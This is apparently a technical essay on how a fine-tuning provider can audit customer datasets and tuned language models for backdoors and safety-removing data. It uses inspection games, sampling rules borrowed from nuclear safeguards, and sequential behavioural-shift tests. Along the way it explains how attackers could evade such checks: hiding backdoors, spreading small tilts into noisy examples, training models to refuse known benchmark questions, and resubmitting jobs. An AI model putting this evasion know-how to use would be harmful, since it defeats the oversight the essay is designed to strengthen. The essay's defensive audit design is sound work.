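
Suppose a provider has two checks and can run only one per job. Check A is a review of the dataset, and check B is a set of questions put to the finished model. Attackers can choose between two attack families. Visible backdoors leave signs in the data that a careful reader could notice, but the model behaves normally when questioned. Innocent-looking data gives a reader little to notice, but a model trained on it answers harmful requests. All the detection rates in the table are assumptions.

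| Provider's plan | Visible backdoors | Innocent-looking data | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Always check B | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Check A with probability 36%, otherwise B | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Both checks on every job | 84% | 64% | 64% |

This is a zero-sum game. The provider chooses a plan (a row), and the attacker, who knows the plan, chooses the column with the lowest rate in that row. A plan therefore guarantees only that rate.

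If the provider picks check A with probability *x*, it catches visible backdoors at a rate of 0.8*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) and innocent-looking data at a rate of 0.1*x* + 0.6(1 − *x*). Raising *x* increases the first rate and lowers the second, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal. At that point, *x* is 0.4/1.1, or about 36%, and both rates are about 42%. With more checks and families, a linear program finds the best probabilities, as it did for dividing audits among job classes.

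The last row assumes that the two checks miss attacks independently. They then both miss the same innocent-looking data 90% × 40% = 36% of the time, so the guarantee is 64%.

If the provider audits every job, always using check B deters only attackers who would lose at least four times as much if caught as they hope to gain. The random choice lowers that threshold to 1.4 times the hoped-for gain, and running both checks lowers it to 0.6 times.

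Knowing the 36% doesn't help attackers, because both families then face the same detection rate. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar game, in which a defender places sensors and an intruder picks a route. The paper identifies a weighted zero-sum case in which the defender does equally well whether it announces its probabilities or both sides choose at the same time.

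If some attacks are more harmful than others, the provider should equalize the expected damage across attacks instead of the detection rates. Suppose a missed visible backdoor does 10 units of damage and missed innocent-looking data does 4. The provider should then use check A on 80% of jobs, which limits the average damage per attack to 3.2 units. If it used check A on only 36% of jobs, the share that equalizes the detection rates, an attacker could do an average of 5.8 units of damage by using visible backdoors.

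### When both checks miss the same attack

Suppose attackers can also use well-hidden backdoors, which show up neither in the data nor under ordinary questioning, and each check catches 5% of them. Any random mix of the two checks also catches 5%, so attackers switch to these backdoors and the guaranteed detection rate falls from 42% to 5%. Running both checks on every job raises it only to about 10%, even if the checks miss independently. At a 5% detection rate, auditing every job deters only attackers who would lose at least 19 times as much if caught as they would gain if missed.

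A provider can find the upper limit for any random choice of one check by taking the highest rate in each column and then the lowest of those rates. In the original table the limit is 60%, so there is some room for a better mix. With well-hidden backdoors the limit is 5%, and no change to the probabilities can raise the rate above that.

Checks can also overlap within a family. Suppose check A catches 10% of innocent-looking datasets and check B catches 60%. Running both catches 60% if B catches everything A does, 64% if the checks are independent, and 70% if they never catch the same dataset. Because the combined rate depends on this overlap, a provider should test its checks on the same jobs and count how often both miss.

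More checks help a lot if their mistakes are independent. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examines groups of models that solve the same task about equally well. If an attack fools each model independently, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially as the group grows. An attack with a 30% chance of fooling each model fools a majority of three models 22% of the time and a majority of eleven 8% of the time. The paper derives similar bounds for models whose mistakes are partly correlated, as long as the models are diverse enough.

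An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that fool many checks at once. Two agents built on the same language model may well miss the same attacks, so a provider probably gains more from checks that use different evidence. Reading the data, questioning the model and examining its weights are probably less likely to miss the same attacks than having three agents read the data.

### When randomizing over checks helps

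Randomizing makes sense only when the provider can't run both checks, since running both guarantees 64% and choosing one at random guarantees 42%. Money may not be the main obstacle to running both, because AI audits are cheap enough to run several on every job, but specialists' time is much scarcer.

False alarms can also limit the number of checks. If ten checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless jobs independently, running all ten wrongly flags 9.6% of those jobs, while running one at random wrongly flags 1%. In their game, Lin and colleagues cap the chance that at least one sensor raises a false alarm, and set separate limits on money and computing capacity.

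A provider that can afford more than one check per job, but not both on every job, can combine the two approaches. With a budget for an average of 1.5 checks per job, its best plan is to run both checks on a random half of jobs. On each remaining job it runs one check, picking A with 18% probability and B otherwise. If the checks miss independently, this guarantees at least a 57% chance of catching an attack.

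The checks must also have different weaknesses. With two checks and two families, mixing helps only if each check is better than the other at catching the family that the other catches least often. Suppose a stronger version of check B caught 70% of visible backdoors and 60% of innocent-looking data. Check A would still be better at catching visible backdoors, but the provider should never use it, because attackers would choose innocent-looking data, which check A catches less often than check B does.

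Finally, attackers must not learn which check the provider has drawn before they choose a dataset. If they did, they would submit innocent-looking data whenever the provider drew check A and a visible backdoor whenever it drew check B. The 36% mix would then catch only 16% of attacks, which is worse than always using check B. The provider should therefore draw the check after the customer has submitted the dataset, and keep the result secret. An attacker may still be able to work out the draw by resubmitting a job.

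### The debate over randomized classifiers

Researchers have argued for more than ten years about whether randomness makes a classifier harder to evade. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, began with a discouraging result. If a defender can learn a rule that separates good inputs from bad ones, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can learn the same rule. When the defender switches at random between two classifiers, the attacker's copy keeps an error of

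Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree and *p* is the probability of using one of them. The error is largest when the defender uses each classifier half of the time.

An even split is also the best defense in their model when an attacker tailors an attack to one of the two classifiers, however accurate each classifier is. The attack always gets past the classifier it targets and gets past the other with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. The improvement is modest if the classifiers are good, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, and at least 95% of targeted attacks would still succeed. In their experiments with spam filters, randomizing helped less as the filters trained on more emails and became more alike.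 If an attacker knows an input that every classifier misses, the attack succeeds whatever probabilities the defender chooses.

Vorobeychik and Li found that a defender facing indiscriminate attacks should usually just use the more accurate classifier. Honest customers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident are a similar case, because they don't choose their data to avoid a check. If half of these accidents resembled one family in the table and half resembled the other, check A would catch 45% of them and the random mix 42%. A provider that randomizes because of attackers would therefore catch slightly fewer accidents.

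Their next paper, *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), added practical limits on what the defender can do and gave a method for computing near-optimal random decisions for large problems. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) instead randomized how strict a single detector is. It found that randomly varying a network intrusion detector's threshold forces attackers to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected loss. A provider could similarly vary the risk score at which it flags a job, though honest customers might object to random standards.

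#### Tests on image classifiers

The idea spread to image recognition, where an attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that if attacks carry even a small penalty, there is no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices. They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better, assuming that the attacker doesn't randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) covers the case where both sides randomize.

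Pinot and colleagues built a mixture by training a second classifier on attacks against the first and using it 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the mixture labelled 55% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. On normal pictures it did slightly worse, at 80% compared with 83%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that that improvement disappeared under a better test. They showed that the usual test could miss attacks that worked on a random mixture, and they developed a test designed for mixtures. In one comparison, a mixture trained by Pinot and colleagues' method scored 61.1% on the usual test and 40.7% on the new one, while a single classifier scored 45.7%. The mixture scored below the single classifier on all five network designs they tried.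 Under the new test, the best probabilities were those that always selected the first classifier, with no randomization.

Dbouk and Shanbhag did not reject random mixtures entirely. A mixture runs only one classifier per input, so it uses much less compute than running all of them. A later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), shows when such mixtures can be effective and proposes a better way to train them.

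Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, explain much of the disagreement. They prove that a mixture of classifiers never does worse under attack than its members do on average. The mixture can beat its best member only if there are inputs where an attacker can fool several classifiers separately but can't fool them all with the same change. They call this the "matching penny gap", after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

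They also prove that when there are only two possible answers, some fixed rule does at least as well as any random mixture. If the mixture picks at random among several classifiers, that rule is a weighted vote. An audit either flags a job or passes it, so the theorem suggests that a provider able to run every check should combine the results instead of randomizing. But the vote needs an answer from every check, so a provider that can run only one still has a reason to choose it at random.

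#### Persistent attackers

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, object that a random defense gives attackers a new chance with every attempt, whereas repeating a failed attack against a fixed defense achieves nothing. If an attack has a 5% chance of success each time, 20 attempts give it a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

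Lucas and colleagues also removed the randomness from three published defenses by using the same noise pattern every time. Two defenses resisted attacks about as well as before. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating among just three fixed patterns restored it. They conclude that these defenses owed their strength to other features, and that the randomness mainly made them harder to test.

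Their objection is weaker for fine-tuning jobs than for images. An attacker must pay for a job on each attempt and may lose an account, whereas resubmitting the same image may cost almost nothing. The objection is still a good reason not to let customers resubmit the same dataset until the randomly chosen checks happen to pass it.

#### Where the question stands now

The recent work most useful to providers is about people, such as loan applicants, who change their behavior to get a better decision. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) let the decision-maker publish the probability of using each classifier, then draw one at random for each decision. The best mixture can't do worse than the best single classifier, because always using one classifier also counts as a mixture. In one of their examples, undeserving applicants could adapt to pass one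 of two classifiers but not both. An even mixture reduced the error rate from 61% to 50%.

Choosing the classifier at random can also make cheating not worth the cost. Someone who would spend up to $1,000 to pass a known classifier would spend at most $500 on a 50% chance of passing. On three real datasets, choosing randomly between just two decision trees beat using the best single tree when cheating was neither very cheap nor very expensive. Adding more trees helped only a little more.

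Geary and Gouk compared randomizing with keeping one fixed classifier secret. Secrecy worked better when people acted alone, but its advantage disappeared once they pooled a few observations. The benefit of randomizing remained, because knowing past decisions doesn't reveal the next draw. Attackers could likewise defeat a provider's secret fixed check by sharing results online.

Researchers are still proposing new random defenses. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train many classifiers on different features of the data and use a randomly chosen few for each decision. They report that attackers need more queries to find an input that gets through, but they tested this on synthetic data, against an attacker who could see only the decisions. The case for randomizing is now narrower than it was in 2020,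 and it applies to a provider that has more useful checks than it can run. All of this evidence comes from other fields, so a provider would have to test the approach on fine-tuning jobs before relying on it.

### Filling in the table

A provider needs a table of detection rates, with a row for each check and a column for each attack family. Egler and colleagues made a start on this by auditing eight attacks with nine sets of tools. Their overall rate of 56.2% is an average over one row, but the solution depends on the separate entries. The provider should set each check's threshold to give the same false positive rate. Otherwise a check could look good simply because it flags almost everything.

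With the study's 20 audits per entry, the estimates are rough. If a check catches an attack in 12 of 20 audits, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If check B really catches 40% of innocent-looking datasets, not 60%, using check A for 36% of jobs would guarantee a detection rate of 29% instead of 42%. A provider that knew the true rate would use check A for 22% of jobs and guarantee 33% detection. About 100 independent audits per entry would narrow the uncertainty to roughly ten percentage points either way.

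As with false alarms, those audits should cover many different datasets. Creating the test models would cost more than auditing them. For eight families with 20 datasets each, a provider would need 160 fine-tuned models, which would cost $19,200 at the study's average price of $120 per model. Running each of four $1 checks five times on every model would cost another $3,200.

Even a carefully measured table will probably overstate how well the checks perform, because it comes from a fixed test of attacks that somebody has already thought of, and an adaptive attacker will search for others that the checks miss. There is little direct evidence of how large the overstatement is for fine-tuning audits, although Egler and colleagues name several kinds of attack that their agent might miss.

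Image classifiers give some idea of how large the gap can be. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three classifiers that another team had trained to have different weaknesses. Each resisted about 87% of attacks aimed at the other two but none of those aimed at itself. If those were the only possible attacks, choosing among the three classifiers at random would resist about 58%. In practice, the random mixture scored 43.4% on the usual test and 14.9% on the one designed for mixtures. Part of the drop may come from differences in how strong the attacks were, but attackers also had better options than the three attacks aimed at single classifiers.

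A provider could allow for this by lowering its estimates. Dbouk and Shanbhag's better test reduced the score in their earlier comparison by about a third. If every rate in the example fell by a third, the best mix would stay the same and its guarantee would fall from 42% to 28%. The best mix would change only if some rates fell by more than others. The rate may fall most for a check that the provider has described publicly, because attackers can prepare for it.

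### New checks or new probabilities

A provider can change how often it uses each check with almost no effort, as soon as it has better estimates. Developing a new check takes longer, but may be the only way to make progress. Suppose the provider develops check C, which examines the model's weights and catches 50% of well-hidden backdoors but nothing else. If it can still run only one check per job, the best plan is to use A on 21% of jobs, B on 37% and C on 42%. The guarantee then rises from 5% to 24%. If the provider could run C on every job in addition to a random choice between A and B, the guarantee would return to 42%.

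Improving check A or B against the attacks they already catch would not help here. Even if both caught every visible backdoor and every innocent-looking dataset, attackers would use well-hidden backdoors, 95% of which would get through.

A new check can be worth adding even if it isn't the best at catching any family of attacks. For example, with the original two families, a new check might catch 50% of visible backdoors and 40% of innocent-looking datasets. To decide whether to add it, the provider can find the mix of attacks against which A and B are equally effective, which is 45% visible backdoors and 55% innocent-looking data. A and B each catch 42% of that mix, and the new check catches 45%, so it is worth adding. The best plan is then to run the new check on 80% of jobs and B on the rest, which guarantees a 44% catch rate whichever family the attacker chooses. The provider no longer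 needs A, although A is still the best at catching visible backdoors.

Lin and colleagues use a similar test to solve games with too many options to list. Their method first solves a small game with a few sensor layouts and routes, then adds promising new options for each side. On games small enough to solve in full, the defender's payoff differed from the exact solution by less than 0.5% on average. Vorobeychik and Li's 2015 method also works in rounds, adding the attacker's best response to the current plan each time.

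A computer can search for the best route through a network, but it can't list every dataset an attacker might invent, so a provider needs people or AI agents to look for attacks that its current checks miss. Each attack they find adds a column to the table. When a new column lowers the guarantee, as it usually does, the old figure was too high, and the provider can now see which check it needs to build.

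Automated searches can also miss some failures. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reviews safety classifiers that keep learning after release. Lattice relies on a separate classifier to find its gaps, so it never learns about an attack that both miss. AdaptiveGuard updates only when an input looks unusual, so it may never learn from harmful content that looks ordinary. The paper's own system searches real traffic for failures, and people confirm a small number of them.

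A fine-tuning provider could do something similar by investigating customers' models that turn out to be harmful after passing an audit. Each one is an example of an attack or accident that got past the checks. The provider can run all its checks on the fine-tuning job behind each model, including those it didn't use the first time. If one of them catches the problem, the provider may only need to use that check more often; otherwise, it needs a new check.

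## How much of a dataset and how much model behaviour to sample

A check's detection rate also depends on how much of the dataset and the model's behaviour the auditor examines. A cheap screen can cover every example in a dataset, but a specialist can't read them all, and a strong AI agent becomes expensive if it studies each one closely. Questioning the finished model takes time and money too. A provider therefore has to decide how large a sample each audit needs.

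### The chance of finding a bad example

Suppose a dataset has *N* examples, *r* of them are bad, and an auditor reads *n* at random. The first bad example escapes if it is among the *N* − *n* that the auditor doesn't read, which has a probability of (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it escapes, the next one escapes with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. As long as *r* is small compared with the number of unread examples, each of these fractions is close to 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance *β* of missing all the bad examples is then

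*β* ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*

Solving for *n* gives the sample size for any chance of a miss that the provider is willing to accept:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*r*))

Nuclear inspectors use the same rule. In a statistics manual for its inspectors, the IAEA (1982) applies it to stores of nuclear material that may not match the operator's records. In one example, a plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want to notice if 1,500 kg is missing. The operator would have to empty at least 75 items to take that much, so checking 470 items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one empty item, which is enough to count as detection.

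The next table applies the rule to a dataset of 10,000 examples.

| Bad examples | Examples to read for a 95% chance | Chance if the auditor reads 20 | Chance if the auditor reads 295 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 10 | 2,590 | 2% | 26% |
| 100 | 295 | 18% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 88% | over 99.9% |

The number of examples an auditor has to read depends much more on the share of bad examples than on the size of the dataset. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad example, the auditor has to read about three divided by that share. If 1% of examples are bad, that is about 300 examples, whether the dataset has 10,000 or a million. This is why a summary of the whole dataset helped Egler and colleagues' agent with the 1% attack.

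The rule slightly overstates the sample needed. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact formula never saves more than three items in the cases that matter for nuclear inspections, so a provider can ignore the difference. Reading time is a bigger concern. If a specialist takes a minute per example, 295 examples take about five hours and 2,590 take about 43 hours. Specialists can look for attacks that make up 1% of a dataset, but for rarer ones a provider needs an AI agent to do most of the reading.

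### When the reader makes mistakes

So far, the auditor has recognized every bad example on sight. If the auditor recognizes each one only with probability *w*, a bad example gives itself away with probability *w* × *n*/*N*, and the required sample becomes

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*r*)) / *w*

An auditor who recognizes half of the bad examples has to read about 590 examples to find a 1% attack, twice as many as before. If there are ten bad examples and the auditor recognizes only 20% of those they read, even reading all 10,000 examples gives an 89% chance of catching one, so the provider needs a better auditor to improve on that.

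Auditors also raise false alarms, and more of them as the sample grows. If an auditor wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000, and one flagged example is enough to flag a job, reading 295 examples would flag 26% of harmless datasets. Requiring two flagged examples would cut this to about 8%, but the auditor would have to read 465 examples to keep a 95% chance of catching a 1% attack. Both figures assume that mistakes occur at random, but in practice they tend to recur on the same kinds of dataset. Having a second auditor check each flagged example would probably help more than requiring a second flag.

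### Sorting the examples first

Items in a nuclear plant hold different amounts of material, so inspectors first sort them into strata (groups of similar items) and then take a random sample from each. If each item in a stratum holds *x* and the inspectors want to detect a total loss of *M*, the IAEA's rule is to check a share 1 − *β*^(*x*/*M*) of that stratum.

This works however the operator divides the theft among the strata. Taking an amount *m* from a stratum means emptying *m*/*x* items. Each escapes detection with probability *β*^(*x*/*M*), so all of them escape with probability *β*^(*m*/*M*). The chance of escaping detection in every stratum is the product of these probabilities, so the exponents add. Since the amounts stolen add up to *M*, the exponents add up to 1, and the overall chance of escaping detection is always *β*.

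The IAEA manual illustrates this with a plant that has 67,730 items in seven strata, of which inspectors check 994. It tries three ways of dividing a theft of 1,500 kg among the strata. The inspectors often miss the theft in any one stratum, but their chance of missing it in all of them is between 4.3% and 4.9%. The manual also calculates sample sizes from a game in which the operator picks the theft that is hardest to detect. These are nearly the same, with 479 and 477 items in the two largest strata instead of 470 and 475.

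For a fine-tuning dataset, *x* is the effect of one bad example on the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a dataset has 2,000 long conversations and 8,000 short ones, that a bad long conversation has five times the effect of a bad short one, and that an attack needs 100 bad short conversations or 20 bad long ones. The rule calls for reading 279 long conversations and 237 short ones, which catches 95% of attacks, whichever kind the attacker uses. If the auditor read the same total number, chosen at random from the whole dataset, they would catch an attacker who used 20 long conversations only 65% of the time.

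Sorting the examples first can also reduce how many the auditor has to read. If a quick screen picks out 500 unusual examples, and all ten bad ones are among them, the auditor needs to read only about 130 of the 500, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. But an attacker who knows how the screen sorts examples will write bad ones that look ordinary, so the auditor should still read a sizeable sample of the rest.

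### How many bad examples an attacker would use

The sample size depends on *r*, which the attacker chooses. Using fewer bad examples makes them harder to find but weakens their effect on the model.

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much material a weapon needs, which sets a lower limit on *r*. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* assumes that an operator will empty as few items as possible to reach this amount, taking the fullest ones when items vary in size. An attacker on a fine-tuning service would likewise prefer the bad examples with the strongest effect.

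A provider has no such physical limit, so it has to find a limit by experiment. It could train models on datasets with different numbers of bad examples and record the smallest number that removes the model's refusals. Ten were enough in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, but they made up the whole dataset, so reading any one of them would have revealed the attack. Ten bad examples among 10,000 might have less effect, because the others also shape the model.

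If an attack needs a minimum number of bad examples, the attacker will use that number and no more. If the effect instead grows in proportion to *r*, an attacker with nothing to lose will choose *r* to maximize

*r* × (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*

This is highest when *r* is about *N*/*n*, so that the auditor would find one bad example on average. If the provider sampled 295 of 10,000 examples, the attacker would use about 34 bad ones and escape a little over a third of the time. If the provider doubled its sample, the attacker would use about 17 and escape just as often, but the average effect of the attacks would halve. A provider that judged larger samples only by the number of attackers caught would therefore underestimate their value.

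The provider usually doesn't know how many bad examples an attacker has. *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) models a similar problem, in which an adversary hides illegal items in several places and neither side knows the other's resources. The inspector tries to maximize the total damage value of the items found, which suits a customs service that wants to seize as much as possible. A dataset auditor needs only one clearly bad example to justify investigating further, so maximizing the chance of finding at least one is a better goal.

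Attackers can also make each example less bad and use more of them. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IAEA prepares for the same tactic in the theft of nuclear material. The agency plans separate samples for a few large thefts, more numerous partial ones, and very many tiny ones, and uses more precise instruments for the smaller thefts. In the uranium example, an operator who took at most a fifth of each item would have to tamper with 375 items instead of 75 to steal the same total. Inspectors would then need to measure only 96 items, but with an instrument that can detect a missing fifth.

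The same trade-off applies to datasets, up to a point. As the bad examples become milder, the auditor needs to read fewer of them but has to read each one more carefully. Eventually each example looks harmless to any reader, and reading them one at a time no longer helps.

### Checking items and checking totals

In their 2002 survey, Avenhaus and colleagues solve two inspection problems that correspond to these two situations. In data verification, one side reports a set of figures, and the inspector remeasures some of the items and compares the results with those figures. In material accountancy, the inspector tests whether the totals balance.

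A provider could use data verification when a customer's examples have checkable answers. For a dataset of labelled support tickets, an inspector could label a sample independently and compare the results with the customer's labels. The inspector then has to decide whether to look for single large differences or add up all the differences. *Optimal Data Verification Tests* (Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski, 1991) proves that adding them is best when the inspector checks every item or only one, and also when the total falsification is small. When the inspector checks two items out of three and the total falsification is large, the paper's calculations suggest that another test does better.

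Material accountancy works like a shop's stocktaking, where the opening stock plus deliveries minus sales should equal what is on the shelves. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, explain that nuclear inspectors calculate the difference between the expected and measured stock and call it "material unaccounted for". Measurement errors mean this difference is rarely exactly zero, so the inspectors raise an alarm only if it is larger than these errors would usually produce.

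Attacks with harmless-looking examples call for a test that adds up evidence across the dataset. Davies and colleagues proved that such attacks can defeat any check that judges examples separately, but a small shift in every example can still show up in the total. Suppose a tool gives each example a suspicion score, and that scores in honest datasets average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while an attacker's examples average 0.05. In a dataset of *N* examples, the shift adds 0.05*N* to the total, while random variation grows only as √*N*, so the shift is easier to detect in larger datasets.

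| Examples in the dataset | Chance that the total reveals the tilt, at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 23% |
| 2,500 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% |

If the provider instead looked for single examples with extreme scores, at the same false positive rate, it would catch this attack about 1.3% of the time in a dataset of 10,000 examples, which is hardly better than flagging datasets at random.

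The table overstates the detection rates, because it assumes that all honest datasets have the same average score. Medical datasets might score higher than invoices for innocent reasons. If the averages of honest datasets vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, as large as the attacker's tilt, the detection rate for 10,000 examples falls from 99.6% to about 9%, and a larger dataset hardly helps. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with badly calibrated scales, since repeating a measurement doesn't remove an error that affects every measurement equally. A provider can reduce the variation by comparing medical datasets with other medical datasets. If that cut the standard deviation to 0.01, the detection rate would recover to 89%.

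Deciding what to add up is harder. Harmfulness, unlike uranium, has no agreed unit of measurement, and an attacker may shift the examples in a direction that the score doesn't measure. One answer is to examine the finished model, because training combines the effects of all the examples. Bao and colleagues' TRACE does this by scoring the total change in a model's weights.

Neither kind of test can replace the other. A nuclear operator can falsify individual records, hide missing material within the measurement errors, or do both. In its manual, the IAEA prefers a statistic that responds to any mix of small falsifications and unexplained losses, and it checks separately for large falsifications. A provider should similarly read a sample of examples and also test the dataset or the model as a whole.

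### The best test for a fixed false alarm rate

Avenhaus and Zamir show that adding up all the scores is the best test against an attacker who expects it, even though the attacker might tilt some examples much more than others.

Their argument starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics. If a provider knows exactly how the attacker tilts the scores, it can calculate a likelihood ratio for every possible set of scores, which is the probability of those scores under the attack divided by their probability in an honest dataset. If the provider will accept a false alarm rate of *f*, the best test flags the sets with the highest ratios until the false alarms add up to *f*. Flagging a set catches some attacks but also adds false alarms, so the provider should start with the sets that catch the most attacks per false alarm.

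If the scores are independent and follow normal distributions, with a tilt of *m*ᵢ and a standard deviation of *σ*ᵢ for example *i*, the likelihood ratio rises with

the sum of (*m*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ²) × scoreᵢ

The best test therefore gives more weight to examples with a large tilt or little random variation. But the provider doesn't know the tilts, because the attacker chooses them. Assume that an attack needs a total tilt of *μ* to work. The solution takes two steps:

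1. If the provider simply adds the scores, an attack raises the average total by *μ* however the attacker spreads the tilt. The attacker gains nothing by spreading it differently.
2. If the attacker makes each tilt proportional to *σ*ᵢ², all the weights in the formula are equal. The best test is then the simple sum, so the provider gains nothing by using another test.

This is a Nash equilibrium, and the detection rate is

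*d* = Φ(*μ*/*σ* − *z*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the total, Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations, and *z* is the threshold that random variation exceeds with probability *f*. For a 1% false alarm rate, *z* is 2.33. The attacker doesn't need to randomize, and hides most of the tilt where the scores are noisiest. In a dataset, that could mean long creative texts, whose scores probably vary more than those of short factual answers.

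Avenhaus and Zamir proved this for possibly correlated measurements made over several periods. The result assumes that the attacker needs a fixed total. If a few strongly tilted examples are enough, the attacker can succeed with a small total, and the provider has to find those examples by reading the data.

Their model also sets the false alarm rate, at the level where breaking the rules is worth exactly as much as complying. With *g* and *L* as in the earlier inspection game, and a false alarm that costs an honest customer *h*, a provider that tests every job needs a detection rate of

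*d* = (*g* + *hf*) / (*g* + *L*)

The new term *hf* appears because false alarms make honesty less attractive. With *L* at four times *g*, it raises the required rate only slightly above the earlier 20%. In the example with 2,500 tilted examples, the test catches 57% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. The provider could raise its threshold until only about 0.04% of honest datasets set off an alarm and still catch 20% of attacks. The 0.04% figure again assumes that honest datasets don't differ in their averages.

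### How many questions to ask a model

Questioning a finished model also samples its behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share *s* of harmful requests, *n* different requests will produce at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. A benchmark of 330 requests, the size that Egler and colleagues used, has a 96% chance of detecting a model that answers 1% of harmful requests. For a backdoor, *s* is close to zero, so the benchmark is very unlikely to detect it.

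One harmful answer doesn't prove much, however, because the base model may give some too, so the auditor has to compare rates. If the base model answers 1% of harmful requests and a tuned model answers 3%, the auditor needs about 600 requests to detect the difference 90% of the time with a 1% false positive rate.

Detecting that a model has changed at all takes far fewer questions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who want to know whether a company runs the model it advertises. The test compares samples of a service's answers with samples from the original model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration, such as compression or fine-tuning, 77.4% of the time. Of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's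 own versions.

*Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color", because each model repeats certain unusual answers. Of 96 services, 92 matched the model they claimed to run. Of the other four, one had substituted a different model, one probably used a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained.

Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model, so the provider needs to know whether the model has also changed in ways that the job's purpose doesn't explain. For example, a billing assistant should answer billing questions differently from its base model, but its answers about weapons should stay the same.

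*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest company could recognize test questions and send them to the model it advertises while serving a different one to customers. The test it proposes uses ordinary-looking questions and asks each only once. An attacker could similarly train a model to refuse the questions in a well-known benchmark and answer others. A provider should therefore write new questions for its audits and make some of them look like everyday use.

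### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

An auditor doesn't have to fix the number of questions in advance. Severe damage to a model may be apparent within 20 answers, while a subtle change may take 2,000 to detect. But checking the results after every answer and stopping at the first suspicious one raises the false alarm rate, because each check is another chance to be misled. Sequential tests let the auditor check repeatedly while keeping that rate under control.

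*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets on each prompt that the tuned model behaves differently from the base model. If the two behave alike, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many prompts the auditor uses. An auditor who flags the model on reaching $20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5% and can stop at any time.

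A scoring tool rates both models' answers to each prompt, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers which scores tend to come from which model, and its output determines the next bet. If the bets make 1% per prompt on average, reaching $20 takes about 300 prompts. The test also divides the money by e^*ε* after each prompt, where *ε* is a tolerance setting, so only changes larger than the tolerance make a profit in the long run.

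The researchers removed the safety training from three open-weight models by fine-tuning them, and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance, the test caught almost 80% of the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B. It needed fewer prompts to catch more heavily altered versions. The false positive rate stayed below 5% when the researchers compared each original model with itself.

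The tolerance *ε* is the most useful part of the test for a provider, because honest fine-tuning also shifts behaviour a little. The provider could run the test on past jobs it knows to be harmless and set *ε* just above the shifts it finds. But like any test of average behaviour, this one would miss a backdoor.

### When the audited party plans for the test

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee et al., 2026) treats sequential testing as a game between a trainer and an auditor who monitors the trainer. The trainer moves a model away from a reference version to gain some reward. The auditor watches the model's answers and shuts it down once a test shows that it has changed. In the paper's example, a company hosts an open-weight model, charges by the length of the answers, and secretly trains the model to write longer ones. A fine-tuning provider, by contrast, trains the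 model itself and audits the customer who supplied the data.

The theory starts from a limit on how fast any test can work. If a test has a false positive rate of at most *f* and always catches a changed model eventually, the average number of answers it needs is at least

log(1/*f*) / KL

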